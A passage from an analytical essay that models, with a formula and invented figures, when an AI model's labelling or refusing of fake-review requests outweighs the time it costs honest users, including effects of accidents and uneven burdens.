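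$$H > \frac{(1-a)\,c}{a\,d}$$

In this example, which uses invented figures, 10% of 1,000 bare requests are abusive, and a label takes one minute of each honest user's time and deters 5% of abusers. Honest users lose 900 minutes in total, and the label prevents five fakes. The label is worth having if each fake does more than 180 minutes' worth of harm, or £60 at £20 an hour. A single shopper misled by a fake review might lose that much by hiring a bad cleaner. If the label deterred 20% of abusers, it would prevent 20 fakes and the threshold would fall to 45 minutes.

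| Case | *a* | *d* | *c* | *H* must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare request | 10% | 5% | 1 minute | 180 minutes |
| Bare request, stronger deterrent | 10% | 20% | 1 minute | 45 minutes |
| Bare request, label that takes 5 seconds to delete | 10% | 5% | 5 seconds | 15 minutes |
| Request for 200 varied reviews | 90% | 5% | 1 minute | 2.2 minutes for the whole request |

As *c* approaches zero, so does the threshold, and even a weak deterrent is worthwhile. For a designer who wanted filler anyway, a well-made placeholder may bring *c* close to zero.

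The last row shows how context changes the answer. Someone who asks for 200 reviews in different voices could be a researcher, but is much less likely to be honest than someone who wants five quotations. If 90% of such requests are abusive, the label is justified when each abusive request would do more than 2.2 minutes' worth of harm, which is less than one second for each of the 200 fakes.

#### What the simple version leaves out

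*d* must count only fakes that never appear, so it excludes those from sellers who get the same text from another tool. The evidence on labels and disclosure prompts doesn't establish *d*, which could easily be close to zero for a professional seller.

The formula also ignores designers' accidents, in which filler goes live by mistake. These come from the honest group, which in the example is nine times as large. If the label prevents an accidental fake in a fraction *p* of honest requests, and such a fake does the same harm as a deliberate one, the threshold becomes

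$$H > \frac{(1-a)\,c}{a\,d + (1-a)\,p}$$

Suppose 1% of the honest requests would have ended in an accident and the label prevents half of them. Then *p* is 0.5%, and the label stops 4.5 accidents as well as five deliberate fakes. The threshold falls from 180 minutes to about 95. Even if the label deterred no sellers, preventing accidents would justify it once a fake did more than 200 minutes' worth of harm. Preventing accidents may therefore be as important a reason for the label as deterring deliberate fakes.

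The average loss, *c*, can hide large differences between honest users. If 95% of them lose nothing and the other 5% lose 20 minutes each, *c* is still one minute, though nearly all of the burden falls on novelists and others whom the label hinders. An assistant can reduce this burden by dropping the condition when someone gives a credible reason, but doing so lets some liars through.

#### Comparing a label with a refusal

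A condition whose benefits outweigh its burden on honest users may still be worse than another option. Suppose a refusal deters half of the abusers but takes up 30 minutes of each honest user's time, because they have to write the text themselves or find another tool. Over the same 1,000 bare requests, it prevents 50 fakes and takes up 27,000 minutes of honest users' time. That is 45 more fakes prevented and 26,100 more minutes lost than with the original label, so refusal is better only if each fake does more harm than the loss of 580 minutes of honest users' time.

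Per thousand requests for 200 varied reviews, the refusal stops 405 more than the label does and takes up 2,900 more minutes of honest users' time. The refusal is better if the harm from each request is equivalent to more than about seven minutes of lost time, or roughly two seconds per review.
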